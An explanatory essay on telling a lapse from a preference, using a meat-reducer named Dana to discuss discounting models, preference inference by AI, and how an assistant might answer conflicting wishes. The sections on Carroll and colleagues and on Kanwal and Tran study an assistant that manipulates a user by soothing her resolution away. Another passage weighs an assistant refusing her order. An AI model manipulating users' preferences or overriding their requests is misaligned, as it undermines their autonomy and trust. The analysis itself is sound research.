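No published study seems to have offered meat reducers a binding commitment and counted how many accept. The closest is *Can interventions affect commitment demand?* (Sadoff and Samek, 2019), which tested a device that restricted participants in a food delivery programme to choosing healthy food. Some participants received information, and others received information and a chance to try the device. Both groups chose healthier food in the short term, and both interventions doubled later demand for the commitment.

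The researchers suggest that people may be naive about how much a commitment would help them. If so, Dana might refuse to hand over the $50 because she is sure she won't need to, and her refusal wouldn't show that her January resolution was insincere.

Accepting a commitment isn't conclusive either. *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, a trial registered by an Oxford researcher to study orders on a meal platform, starts from evidence that some people ask for commitments by mistake. They might misunderstand the offer or forget how often they eat with friends. A good trial with meat reducers would therefore let people live with the commitment for a few weeks and then ask whether they wanted to renew it.

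It would also have to turn "eat less meat" into terms somebody could enforce. Dana might agree to forfeit the money if she ate beef on a weekday, which would cover Fridays with colleagues and leave her free to eat her grandmother's stew on Sunday.

### A failed will or a revised judgment

These trials are evidence against the simplest version of the cheap-talk view. Many people who said they wanted to eat less meat reported doing so after little more than a request and a diary, and in Loy and colleagues' trial the firmest intentions led to the largest cuts once people had plans. The weakness-of-will view fits the results better, since people who got help ate less meat and, in the one trial that measured satisfaction, were more satisfied afterwards. But on that view, help with self-control in particular should have made a large difference, and the tips added very little.

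The economist's generous reading is hard to rule out. Cafeteria customers bought less meat when it became slightly harder to buy, and pledgers went back to eating meat when the pledge ended. The rise in satisfaction counts against this reading, but it comes from one small trial. The views may also be right about different people. We can't tell from an average how many of the German students were struggling with temptation and how many had never got round to changing what they bought.

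A return to meat is particularly hard to interpret because people learn things by trying to give it up. Suppose Dana goes a month without beef and then starts eating it again. She may have found that she was tired all the time, that decent vegetarian cooking took an hour she didn't have, or that her sister stopped inviting her to dinner. If she concludes that cutting down isn't worth the trouble, she has revised her judgment and isn't weak-willed in Holton's sense, but if she still thinks she should be eating beans, her will has failed. Neither a food diary nor her receipts would show which of these happened.

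Cravings make this harder still. A strong craving in the fourth week might wear Dana down, or it might persuade her that a life with less meat would be more unpleasant than she had expected. That belief would give her a reason to reconsider, but possibly a misleading one. Piazza and colleagues point out that cravings might have levelled off or declined if the study had lasted longer than 28 days. Someone who gives up after a month because she expects to crave bacon for ever could be making an honest mistake.

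One hint about what the pledgers thought is that, a month after the pledge, both groups in their trial agreed somewhat less than at the start that eating meat is necessary, normal, natural and nice. The pledgers were eating as much meat as before but found the usual defences of it slightly less convincing. If most of them had gone back to meat because they had come to think better of eating it, we would expect them to find those defences more convincing. But they may never have judged that they should eat less.

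Veganuary's survey seems to point the same way. Of the respondents who weren't fully vegan after six months, 94% said they would probably try again. People who had decided the diet was a bad idea wouldn't say that, but they might not have answered the survey, and it is easy to say you will try again.

A second offer of help would be more informative. Dana has a reason to accept it if her will failed but not if she has changed her mind, and by then she knows how hard the first attempt was. None of these trials made a second offer to the people who had returned to meat.

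## Whether an AI can tell a lapse from a preference

An AI system can rarely run a trial on Dana. It usually has to infer what she wants from a record of what she ordered. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning or inverse planning. The system uses a model of how preferences lead to choices to work out which preferences would explain her orders.

The model predicts how likely a person is to make each choice, given her preferences. For example, a woman who much prefers beef might order it nine times in ten, while a woman who slightly prefers beans might order beef four times in ten. A system can use these rates to infer Dana's preference from her orders. If it starts with even odds that she is like either woman, one beef order raises the chance that she prefers beef to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, and a second raises it to 84%.

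Whether an AI can tell a lapse from a preference depends on its model of how preferences lead to choices. Most such models assume that people choose what they like best, apart from random slips. But someone who smokes every day and wishes he didn't is not slipping at random. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's preferences and how rationally she pursues them, so an AI needs some assumptions about people's mistakes that don't come from observing their behaviour.

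### A vegetarian cafe and a donut shop

The smoker is an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which presents a forward model in which people can be tempted. The paper imagines people walking around a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, which goes past a donut shop, and ends up eating at the donut shop. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started.

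The model explains Alice's walk by hyperbolic discounting, which means weighing rewards by how near they are in a way that can reverse a person's preferences. A reward that is d steps away counts for only a fraction of its full value:

**discount factor = 1/(1 + kd)**

The constant k sets how steeply the person discounts future rewards. If k is 1, a reward one step away counts for half its value, and a reward three steps away for a quarter. A reward's value falls quickly over the first steps of delay and more slowly after that. That is why someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

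Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a naive agent. She expects to keep weighing the options as she does now, so she doesn't foresee that she will choose the donuts once she is next to them. Beth has similar tastes but is a sophisticated agent, who predicts her own future choices correctly. She takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid passing the donut shop.

Running the model backwards on Alice's walk gives two main explanations, that she chooses very erratically or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it. She can't value it very much more, or she would have walked past the donuts.

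Evans and colleagues then gave the model three outings by one person, who went to the donut chain twice and to the cafe once. The model put the probability that she preferred the cafe at 0.59, with a margin of error of 0.05. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts, and had to treat the trip to the cafe as a random slip. The first model's inference depended on her route to the cafe, because she took Beth's detour, and people seldom walk further to avoid a shop unless they expect that they would otherwise go in.

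This result is useful because it shows that a system can count fewer visits to the cafe and still reasonably judge that the person probably prefers it. But 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it depends on how likely the researchers assumed erratic behaviour to be. The probability rose when they assumed erratic behaviour was less likely.

### What human judges made of the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with people's, because they had no real diners to check it against. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two earlier outings that suggested a preference for the cafe, then saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They rated several explanations for the walk, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

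People who hadn't seen the earlier outings were less inclined to mention temptation. When 71 of them wrote their own explanations, they more often suggested an ordinary preference or a mistaken belief, such as that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop or that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model also rated these explanations above temptation. Someone who knows only that Dana ate one burger should probably not assume she lapsed either.

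In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three outings with two donut visits, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may well have been evenly split, but many of them did not just count visits.

The judges also knew that vegetarian food has a better reputation than donuts, which wasn't part of the model's input. In the experiments on the true self, people tended to credit others with whichever desire they themselves thought better. Some judges may have favoured the cafe for that reason and not because of the detour. Researchers could check by swapping the signs, so that the walker sets out for donuts and gives in to a vegetarian cafe on the way. The model would then infer a preference for donuts, but people might not.

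Evans and colleagues make it a priority for later work to find a better standard than human judgment. Their setting involves food, but the walkers choose between a few squares on a map, and nobody cooks for them or teases them about what they order.

### Why the model prefers the lentils

The same arithmetic applies to Dana's dinner. Suppose k is 1 and a burger gives her 6 when she eats it. Lentils give her only 2 when she eats them, but another 7 one step later.

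Three steps before the meal, the burger is worth 6/4, or 1.5. The lentils are worth 2/4 + 7/5, or 1.9, so she plans to have lentils. At the table, the burger is worth its full 6 and the lentils are worth 2 + 7/2, or 5.5, so she orders the burger.

| When Dana compares them | Burger | Lentils | She favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps ahead | 1.5 | 1.9 | Lentils |
| Two steps ahead | 2.0 | 2.4 | Lentils |
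| One step ahead | 3.0 | 3.3 | Lentils |
| At the table | 6.0 | 5.5 | Burger |
| With no discounting | 6.0 | 9.0 | Lentils |

She will plan to have lentils and then order a burger only if the later reward is between about 5 and 8. If it were less than 5, she wouldn't plan to have lentils even three steps ahead, and if it were more than 8, she would order them at the table as well. So a system that sees her do this learns roughly how much the lentils are worth to her.

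It doesn't learn which choice shows her real preference. Evans and colleagues define a person's preference as her utility without discounting (the last row of the table). By that definition, Dana prefers lentils by 9 to 6, and the burger is a mistake. Someone could instead define her preference as whatever she favours when she has to choose, in which case she prefers the burger. The numbers and the predicted orders are the same under both definitions.

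The definition seems natural for Dana because she planned to have lentils. It seems less natural for a woman who halves the value of a reward for every step she has to wait. Like Dana, she would value the burger at 6 and the lentils at 5.5 at the table. Three steps ahead, she would value them at 0.75 and about 0.69, so she would never plan to have lentils. Evans and colleagues' model doesn't include people like her, but if we applied their definition to her, it would imply that she prefers lentils too. Many people would say that she just doesn't care much about what happens later.

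The model also doesn't represent second-order desires. Its numbers cover the food, when it arrives and how steeply Dana discounts, but not whether she wishes burgers didn't appeal to her. Suppose a colleague has the same numbers as Dana but doesn't mind when his plans change, and thinks a life without impulse would be dull. The model would treat them alike, whereas Armstrong's proposal would have an AI look for a bias only in Dana.

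The system would probably treat Ray, the reluctant hunter, like Dana. In October he plans to shoot a deer, and in November pity stops him. If the system represents his pity as a strong immediate deterrent and his pride in hunting as a later reward, it will infer that he prefers to shoot. It would then favor the desire that is stronger when the choice is still far off, whether or not that desire is wise.

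A delayed benefit also fits some reasons for eating lentils better than others. A man who eats them for his heart gets most of the benefit later. If Dana eats them because of how farms treat pigs, it is less clear why the benefit should come one step after dinner. She may be tempted because the burger is vivid and the pig is out of sight, and delay doesn't capture that difference.

### More data may not settle it

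Even a system that knows exactly how Dana discounts may be unable to tell a lapse from a preference. Suppose it knows that k is 1 but sees only what she orders at the table. Lentils worth 2 now and 7 later have a discounted value of 5.5, the same as lentils worth 5.5 now and nothing later. She would order the burger in both cases. Without discounting, she would prefer the lentils in the first case and the burger in the second.

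Watching her order in advance would separate these two possibilities, but this kind of ambiguity is much more general. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that it arises in nearly all settings where decisions end after a limited number of steps. However long a system watches a hyperbolic discounter in such a setting, some other set of rewards would produce exactly the same behaviour but make a different course of action best for someone who discounted consistently. Evans and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by assuming that the walker cares only about the restaurants and that each one is worth the same to her on every outing.

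Skalse and Abate also point out that when someone's preferences change as a reward gets closer, it is no longer clear what "best" means. In their example, someone buys a gym membership intending to exercise, then finds at the gym that she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and goes home, a sophisticated one foresees this and never buys it, and a resolute one sticks to her original ranking and exercises. Resoluteness is close to Holton's idea of keeping a resolution, and a resolute Dana would eat the lentils. But Skalse and Abate present all three as reasonable ways to extend the usual idea of an optimal choice, and they give no mathematical reason to favour the resolute one.

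### The host who keeps refilling the chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models temptation as a conflict between two systems in one person. It introduces the model with the example of a party. You finish a bowl of potato chips, and your host, who wants to please you but looks only at what you ate, concludes that you love them and refills the bowl. You finish that one too, and go home wishing you had eaten less.

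In the model, an impulsive system 1 reacts to each item, and if it likes the item, the person automatically takes another. Otherwise, a forward-looking system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to start at all, knowing that system 1 may take over. The model is mainly about videos and posts, but it applies easily to the party.

Suppose each helping is worth 3 to a guest while she still wants the food, and she loses 1 with every helping because she could have been talking to someone. After each helping, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, system 1 takes another helping anyway with probability p each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the food's "moreishness". On average she eats 1/(1 − q) helpings that she wants and p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. Each wanted helping leaves her 2 better off, and each unwanted one leaves her 1 worse off.

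| Food | q | p | Helpings eaten | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Better salad | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chips | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish chips | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |

The guest eats three helpings of the better salad and three of the ordinary chips, but the salad does her twice as much good. A host who counts only helpings can't tell the two apart, and would rank the very moreish chips above both. If those chips were any more moreish, she would be better off skipping the party. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users of a website suddenly quit.

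A sensible host wouldn't ban chips, since the guest gets something out of ordinary ones. He would refill the salad freely and the chips more carefully, which requires some evidence besides an empty bowl.

Nothing in the model justifies siding with system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues say that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as her "actual" ones. Infante and colleagues would object, since they doubted that reflective thinking contains a full set of preferences. Anyone who thinks neither kind of desire outranks the other could accept the arithmetic without calling the last column the guest's benefit.

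The model fits eating sausages at a barbecue very well, because people often take another without deciding to. It fits Dana's order less well. She read a menu, perhaps asked about the sauces, and waited ten minutes for her food, so her reflective system had plenty of time to intervene.

### Teaching an app what you want

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when it is worth a person's while to turn down what an algorithm offers in order to signal what they prefer. In this model, the person's deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, and their impulsive system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm offers whatever it predicts will hold people longest.

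Shirali's examples are music services and chatbots, but a food delivery app could work in much the same way. Dana's reflective system controls whether she opens the burger page, and her impulsive system controls how much she puts in the basket. If most customers are happy with burgers, she can steer the app only by not opening a page she would have partly enjoyed.

Suppose that, by her reflective system's standards, a lentil meal is worth 10 and a burger meal 8. By Shirali's formula, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 orders ahead. If she is less patient than that, she takes the burgers and the app keeps showing them, so in effect it has trained her to suit its goal.

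A signal that takes a little effort to send makes this easier. Suppose the app adds a button marked "show me less of this", pressing it is a nuisance that counts as 1, and burgers bring the app twice as much business as lentils. She then has to look 3.5 orders ahead instead of 5. Pressing the button doesn't improve her lunch, so people who love burgers have no reason to press it.

Shirali proves these results mathematically but doesn't test them on users. Shirali also assumes the app already knows how each type of customer behaves. A real app might take Dana's refusals to mean she wasn't hungry, or that the burger place was too expensive.

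### Past choices against written instructions

Dana could also tell the system what she wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared what an AI model could learn from people's choices with what it could learn from their written instructions. They analysed data from 267 Americans who chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt explaining how they liked to choose, and later chose from 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's earlier choices and another copy the prompt, and had both predict the new choices.

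| What the model had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices, if they were informative, were enough to match the written prompt. People seem to have found it hard to put their preferences into words, since Claude's versions of the prompts did better. People also couldn't tell which method suited them. When one copy was better than the other and they had to pick one to choose for them, 56% picked the better one, which is not clearly better than guessing.

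Ellis and Huang scored each copy by how well it predicted what people later chose, so their result doesn't show that an AI should trust Dana's receipts over her resolution. Their measure is reasonable for lotteries, because few people regret a lottery choice as a failure of will. But if they had scored predictions of Dana's dinners this way, a copy that learned to expect burgers would have done well even if every burger was a lapse, and a prompt saying "I want to eat less meat" would have looked like a poor description of her.

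Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge because of impatience or a wish to look good, and they leave such cases to future research. Both causes are common with meat. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) starts from the economist's assumption that choices reveal preferences, so recommendations that improve someone's welfare must be consistent with what she chose.

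Language models may make the same assumption without being told to. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models such as GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions and found that the models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. Much better models have since replaced those, but a model that still did this would be too quick to infer a preference for burgers when someone eats one.

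Models also differ in how they respond when the choices and the written prompt conflict. Ellis and Huang gave some copies both. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49%. If this carried over to food, two assistants with the same information about Dana might suggest different dinners.

### People also change their answers without temptation

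Before a system treats a change of plan as a lapse, it needs to account for how often people change their answers anyway. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Everyone took part in at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the cases came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answers to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult.

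People don't have cravings to give a kidney to patient A, so these changes are unlikely to be weakness of will in any familiar sense. If people's food choices are as changeable, some of Dana's departures from her plan will mean very little. Food choices may well be even less stable, because people like variety. Someone who has lentils on Tuesday and beef on Friday may simply not want lentils twice in a week.

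Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, but couldn't tell whether these people had worked out what mattered to them or had just got tired. An AI should presumably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices looked the same in both. The researchers call this a fundamental limit of learning from choices, and suggest collecting people's reasons as well. Dana's return to beef in March raises the same difficulty, and a craving is another possible explanation for it.

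### Observations that would help

A system would learn more from how Dana arranges her meals and what she says about them afterwards than from a longer list of her orders.

- She orders differently in advance. An office canteen could ask her on Monday what she wants on Friday, and let her change it at the counter. If she changes from lentils to beef again and again but hardly ever the other way, temptation is a likely cause. Random changes should go in both directions. Kleinberg and colleagues give online and in-person grocery shopping as a place to look for this kind of inconsistency, with vegetables as what people think they should buy and ice cream as what they want. But she might also order lentils on Monday because her colleagues can see the list.
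- She avoids temptation. If she takes Beth's detour, or books a restaurant with no burgers, she probably expects to give in otherwise. But a naive person wouldn't bother with either.
- She regrets the meal. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend on a website and comparing it with how much they spent. A survey could ask Dana how many burgers she wanted to eat last month and compare that with her receipts. As in the British meal diaries, regret isn't always a sign of a lapse. It is also a poor thing for a system to minimise, since someone who never eats out will never regret a restaurant meal.
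- She pays for a restriction. In the example with k = 1, a sophisticated Dana three steps ahead would give up as much as 0.4 to have the burger taken off the menu, because she expects it to be worth 1.5 to her and the lentils 1.9. A naive Dana would pay nothing, since she expects to have the lentils anyway, so a refusal tells the system little.

Any one of these signs could mislead, but several together would be hard to explain as a simple liking for beef. If Dana orders lentils on Mondays, switches to beef on Fridays, regrets it on Saturdays and pays the canteen to stop her switching, a system can be fairly confident that her Friday orders don't fully reflect what she wants.

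They would still not show that she has a second-order desire. A woman might do all four because she thinks she ought to eat lentils, and still be fond of her craving for burgers. They also would not show that the Monday plan is wiser. Ray could promise his brothers in October that he would shoot, avoid looking the deer in the eye, regret sparing it, and pay a forfeit whenever he lowered his rifle.

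### From eating less meat to valuing animals

Suppose a system correctly concludes that Dana wants to eat less meat and that her burgers are lapses. It might then infer, perhaps too quickly, that she values animals. If many people are like her, it might also infer that people in general care about farm animals more than their shopping suggests.

The wish to eat less meat doesn't support this step by itself. Health was the most common motive in the British survey of people who intended to cut down, and nearly half didn't mention animal welfare, so a system that assumed they were all thinking of animals would often have been wrong. Even Dana's reading about farms doesn't settle her motive, since polluted rivers may have upset her more than crowded pigs.

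The models of temptation can't fill this gap. In the example, the lentils gave Dana 7 one step after the meal. That 7 could stand for lower cholesterol, money saved, or relief at having spared an animal. She would plan and order the same way in each case, so a system could get every number right without identifying what she cares about.

The difference would show up in other choices. Suppose a shop starts selling beef grown from cells, with the same taste, price and fat as ordinary beef but no slaughter. A man who is cutting down for his heart has no more reason to eat it than ordinary beef, but a woman who objects only to what happens to cattle could eat it happily. The system could also look at whether someone pays more for eggs from better-kept hens or gives to animal charities. These signs are imperfect too, because some people buy expensive eggs for the taste.

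Someone can value animals without wanting to eat less meat. Some people, for example, object to cruel farms and buy their meat from kinder ones. A person who cuts down for the sake of animals has made a decision about her own meals, and she may or may not think that others should do the same or that an animal's suffering matters as much as a person's.

An AI that mistakes a person's reason for eating less meat can give advice that works against it. A man who wants less red meat for the sake of his heart may be glad to replace beef with chicken, and many people who are cutting down do seem to be eating more poultry. But chickens are so much smaller than cattle that it takes far more of them to supply the same amount of meat. If the AI recommended the same swap to a woman who was cutting down for the sake of animals, she would eat less beef, as she had planned, but many more animals would be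 killed to feed her.

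## What an AI assistant should do when a user's wishes conflict

An assistant that talks with Dana can ask her what she wants instead of inferring everything from her receipts. But her answers may conflict. Suppose in January she told an AI assistant she wanted to eat less meat and asked it to help. In March she tells the same assistant to order her a beef burger, without mentioning her earlier request.

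The assistant could place the order, refuse it, remind her of January and then do as she says, or follow rules she set beforehand for evenings like this.

| Response on Friday | View that supports it best | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order the burger | What people choose shows what they value | She is lapsing, and this is when she wanted help |
| Refuse, and offer beans | Second-order desires should decide | She has changed her mind, or always meant to have this burger |
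| Remind her once, then obey | Meat eating is often weakness of will | The reminder does nothing, or turns into nagging |
| Follow rules she set in advance | Neither kind of desire outranks the other | She set the rules in an unusual mood |

The economist would place the order, because Dana is an adult buying her own dinner and she asked for it plainly. But she also chose to ask for help in January, much as the diner in Gul and Pesendorfer's example books a vegetarian restaurant in the morning. If the assistant always gives way on Friday, Dana can't use it to avoid temptation.

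Refusing fits the rule Armstrong first proposed, by which higher-order desires override all lower ones. Refusing makes sense only if Dana wants to keep to her plan even when she wants a burger, and wants this enough to have somebody else enforce it. The assistant can't infer either of these things from "Help me eat less meat." She may also have had a bad blood test, or be ordering for a colleague. She can phone the restaurant herself, so a refusal might mainly teach her to order burgers some other way.

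Ray, the reluctant hunter, might ask an assistant in October to help him go through with the hunt, then tell it in November to cancel his trip. An assistant that held people to their resolutions would also have to refuse to cancel it.

A reminder suits the weakness-of-will view, especially Descartes' idea that people let their attention drift from what they have judged best. If Dana orders the burger anyway, she does so with her plan in mind, so the assistant can infer more from her order than if it had not reminded her. The reminder should fit the plan. If she was aiming for one beef dinner a week, it would help to mention that this is her third, but a paragraph about cattle would be an argument she didn't ask for.

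The assistant could also have asked Dana in January how to handle lapses. She might want a reminder, a ten-minute delay or a refusal, and she might want to exempt dinners with colleagues. This approach should appeal to people who think neither kind of desire outranks the other, because the assistant doesn't have to decide which desire reflects what Dana really wants. It should also appeal to Frankfurt's followers, since her answer would show whether she has a second-order volition.

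Still, Dana's rules bind her later, when she may want something different. She may set them just after a large lunch, when giving up burgers seems easy. She therefore needs a way to change them, perhaps with a day's delay so that she can't drop them while ordering. If she turns out to be short of iron, she can wait until Saturday to eat beef.

### Is a reminder worth the annoyance?

A rough calculation shows why a reminder can do better than a refusal. In the British meal diaries, people who intended to cut down regretted 46% of the meals at which they ate meat. Suppose Dana would regret the same share of her burgers, and that a burger is 5 points worse for her than beans if she regrets it and 5 points better if she doesn't. If the assistant refused every burger order and she ate beans instead, she would be 0.4 points worse off per order on average. Now suppose a reminder annoys her by 0.2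 points each time, but makes her switch to beans in 30% of the cases she would have regretted and in none of the others. With reminders, she would be 0.49 points better off per order on average.

| Response | Average gain per order, compared with silently obeying |
|---|---|
| Refuse, so that she eats beans | (0.46 × 5) − (0.54 × 5) = −0.40 |
| Remind her once | (0.46 × 0.3 × 5) − 0.2 = +0.49 |

Refusing makes her worse off on average, even though she would regret nearly half of her orders. The reminder is worthwhile if it changes at least 9% of those orders. It may not change that many, since the German students who got morning tips about temptation did little better than those who got none. A message when she orders might work better than one at breakfast, but that trial didn't test this.

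If Dana regretted more than about 56% of her burgers, refusing would score higher than reminding. Many people would still object to refusing, because the calculation counts only how the dinners turn out, not who decides. In the calculation, Dana's regret on Saturday also determines whether Friday's order counts as a mistake.

### Judging the year from its end

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems inevitably change what people want, so designers should govern that change instead of aiming at a fixed set of preferences. One of their formal requirements is that the person later approves of what happened.

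They write τ for a whole course of events, including what the person wanted and believed at each step and what the AI did. They write θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. The measure D(τ; θ_T) is high if she would then prefer some readily available change to what happened. An AI may follow a policy only if

**D(τ; θ_T) < ε**

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran call this requirement reflective endorsement.

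Suppose Dana looks back in December on a year of Fridays. If the assistant ordered forty burgers without comment, she may think it could easily have reminded her, and the score will be high. If it refused forty burgers, she may wish it had been less strict. This approach suits a plan to eat less meat because it is based on the whole pattern rather than each dinner.

The result depends on when Dana looks back. She might be glad of the burger during the meal, sorry on Saturday and indifferent five years later. Kanwal and Tran fix a single date for simplicity, and mention that designers could use a longer window. They also leave open how to measure her dissatisfaction. The formula uses whatever preferences she has at the end, including any that the assistant gave her, and despite its name it doesn't require her to have reflected.

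### An assistant that makes her easier to please

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case much like Dana's. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly without guilt and be truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

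Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a model in which the scores a person gives to events change with her state of mind, and the AI can influence that change. They compare eight rules for deciding which of her scores the AI should maximise.

To see how some of these rules work, suppose an assistant will handle ten Friday dinners for Dana. In January, she scores a bean dinner at 2 and a burger at −3. If the assistant supports her plan to eat less meat, she eats beans ten times and her scores stay the same. If it were instead to order a burger on the first Friday and tell her that nobody keeps these resolutions, she would score a burger at 4 and beans at 1 from the second Friday on.

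| Whose scores count | Support and ten bean dinners | Soothing and ten burgers | The rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's at the time of each dinner | 20 | 33 | Soothing |
| Dana's at the end | 20 | 40 | Soothing |
| Dana's in January | 20 | −30 | Support |

If each dinner is counted by the score she gives it at the time, the result depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Support wins by 6 to 5 over three Fridays, but soothing wins by 9 to 8 over four. Making an AI short-sighted isn't a general solution. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system that looks only one step ahead keeps showing people clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust they will lose in it.

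The January scores give the answer most people would want here. But an assistant that always used them would keep steering Dana towards beans even if she had changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI encourages him until he becomes one, and he then finds that he hates the life. An assistant that always followed the January scores could likewise persuade Dana to keep eating lentil dinners that she had come to dread.

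Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. Suppose that without the assistant Dana would eat five burgers and five bean dinners. Those dinners are worth −5 by her January scores and 25 by her soothed scores. Switching to ten bean dinners would lower the soothed total to 10, and switching to ten burgers would lower the January total to −30. Any other change to the mixture would also lower one of the totals, so the assistant should leave her dinners as they were. Carroll and colleagues admit that following their rule will often mean doing nothing.

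Kanwal and Tran's test resembles the rule that uses Dana's scores at the end, which favours soothing by the widest margin. To guard against manipulation, they also limit how far and how fast an AI may shift people's preferences, compared with what would have happened under some baseline. The AI must not increase people's factual errors. It should avoid creating conflicts between what people want and their longer-term commitments, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

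These would stop the assistant from soothing Dana with falsehoods such as "Nobody keeps these resolutions." But every Friday it could still truthfully say that one burger makes almost no difference to the climate and that plenty of thoughtful people eat beef.

The limit on influence has trouble with this because it measures how far Dana's preferences have moved, regardless of direction. Suppose that without help she would choose beans on 30% of Fridays by December. One assistant teaches her to cook them well and raises this to 60%. Another soothes her and lowers it to 0%. Both have moved her by 30 percentage points, though she asked only for the increase.

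Designers could choose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational AI might have to match a human tutor, and Dana's assistant could similarly be compared with a helpful friend. But using this standard assumes that a friend's kind of influence is good. Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework needs such value judgments, and that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases like addiction.

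The assistant would probably do better to ask Dana in January which kinds of influence she would accept. She might welcome recipes and encouragement but not want anyone to talk her out of her plan. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such wishes directly, and suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences as well as events. Second-order desires would then limit how the assistant may change Dana but would not automatically determine what she eats, which is a narrower role than Armstrong first gave them.

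### Questions that change the answers

Asking Dana what she wants can also influence her, which is a problem for Armstrong's later proposal too. An assistant could offer the same reminder by asking "Shall I help you keep your promise?" or "Shall I interfere with your dinner?" Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same.

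Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, deliberately use conversation to help people work out what they think. Their system goes through these steps:

1. A person names a value, such as respect. She looks at a few varied examples of how a software agent behaves, and explains whether each one fits the value.
2. A language model guesses which features of the examples matter to her, and suggests others she might consider.
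3. She replies, and can go back and revise her earlier answers.
4. The system finds an example that it is especially unsure how she would judge, and asks her about it.
5. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples as she would.

In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples in a small grid of orchards was treating the other agents respectfully. In the other, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger when it couldn't avoid harming someone. The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average. Afterwards everyone judged 50 scenarios, and Blair and colleagues used some of these to test how well the system could predict each person's answers. They compared it with a version that received people's explanations of the examples but didn't discuss them.

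| Study | Correct with the conversation | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour (21 people) | 68% | 59% |
| Self-driving car (9 people) | 65% | 53% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the conversation helped, but the system was still wrong about a third of the time. It used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and a current one might do much better. In the car study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's own answers reached 79%. An assistant that Dana has used for a year might also learn more from her many small decisions than from one thoughtful conversation.

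The conversations also changed what people thought. In the apple study, seven of the 21 went back to revise their answers, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had made them rethink what respect meant. The system was designed to help people do this. But people judged the test scenarios after the conversation, so if the suggestions had persuaded someone to adopt a view, the system could have scored well by predicting that view. Researchers could check for this by having two versions suggest different features to similar people and seeing whether those people end up with different definitions.

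Dana's assistant could use the same method with dinners, asking her about a burger with colleagues, her grandmother's stew and a chicken sandwich on a train. She might discover that she minds buying meat but not eating what somebody has cooked for her. Asking next whether she has considered giving up chicken too may give her an idea she wouldn't otherwise have had. That seems acceptable if the assistant is just as willing to ask whether her plan is too strict.

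### Standards for the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people's preferences change too much over time and between situations for an AI to aim simply at satisfying them. It proposes that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should agree on.

Whether an assistant should mention Dana's New Year's resolution on Friday depends partly on its role. A waiter who brought it up would be out of line, and perhaps an app that only delivers food would be too. A diet coach who said nothing as she ordered a third burger would be doing a bad job. A general-purpose assistant that agreed in January to help her, and also places her orders, has taken on some of both roles.

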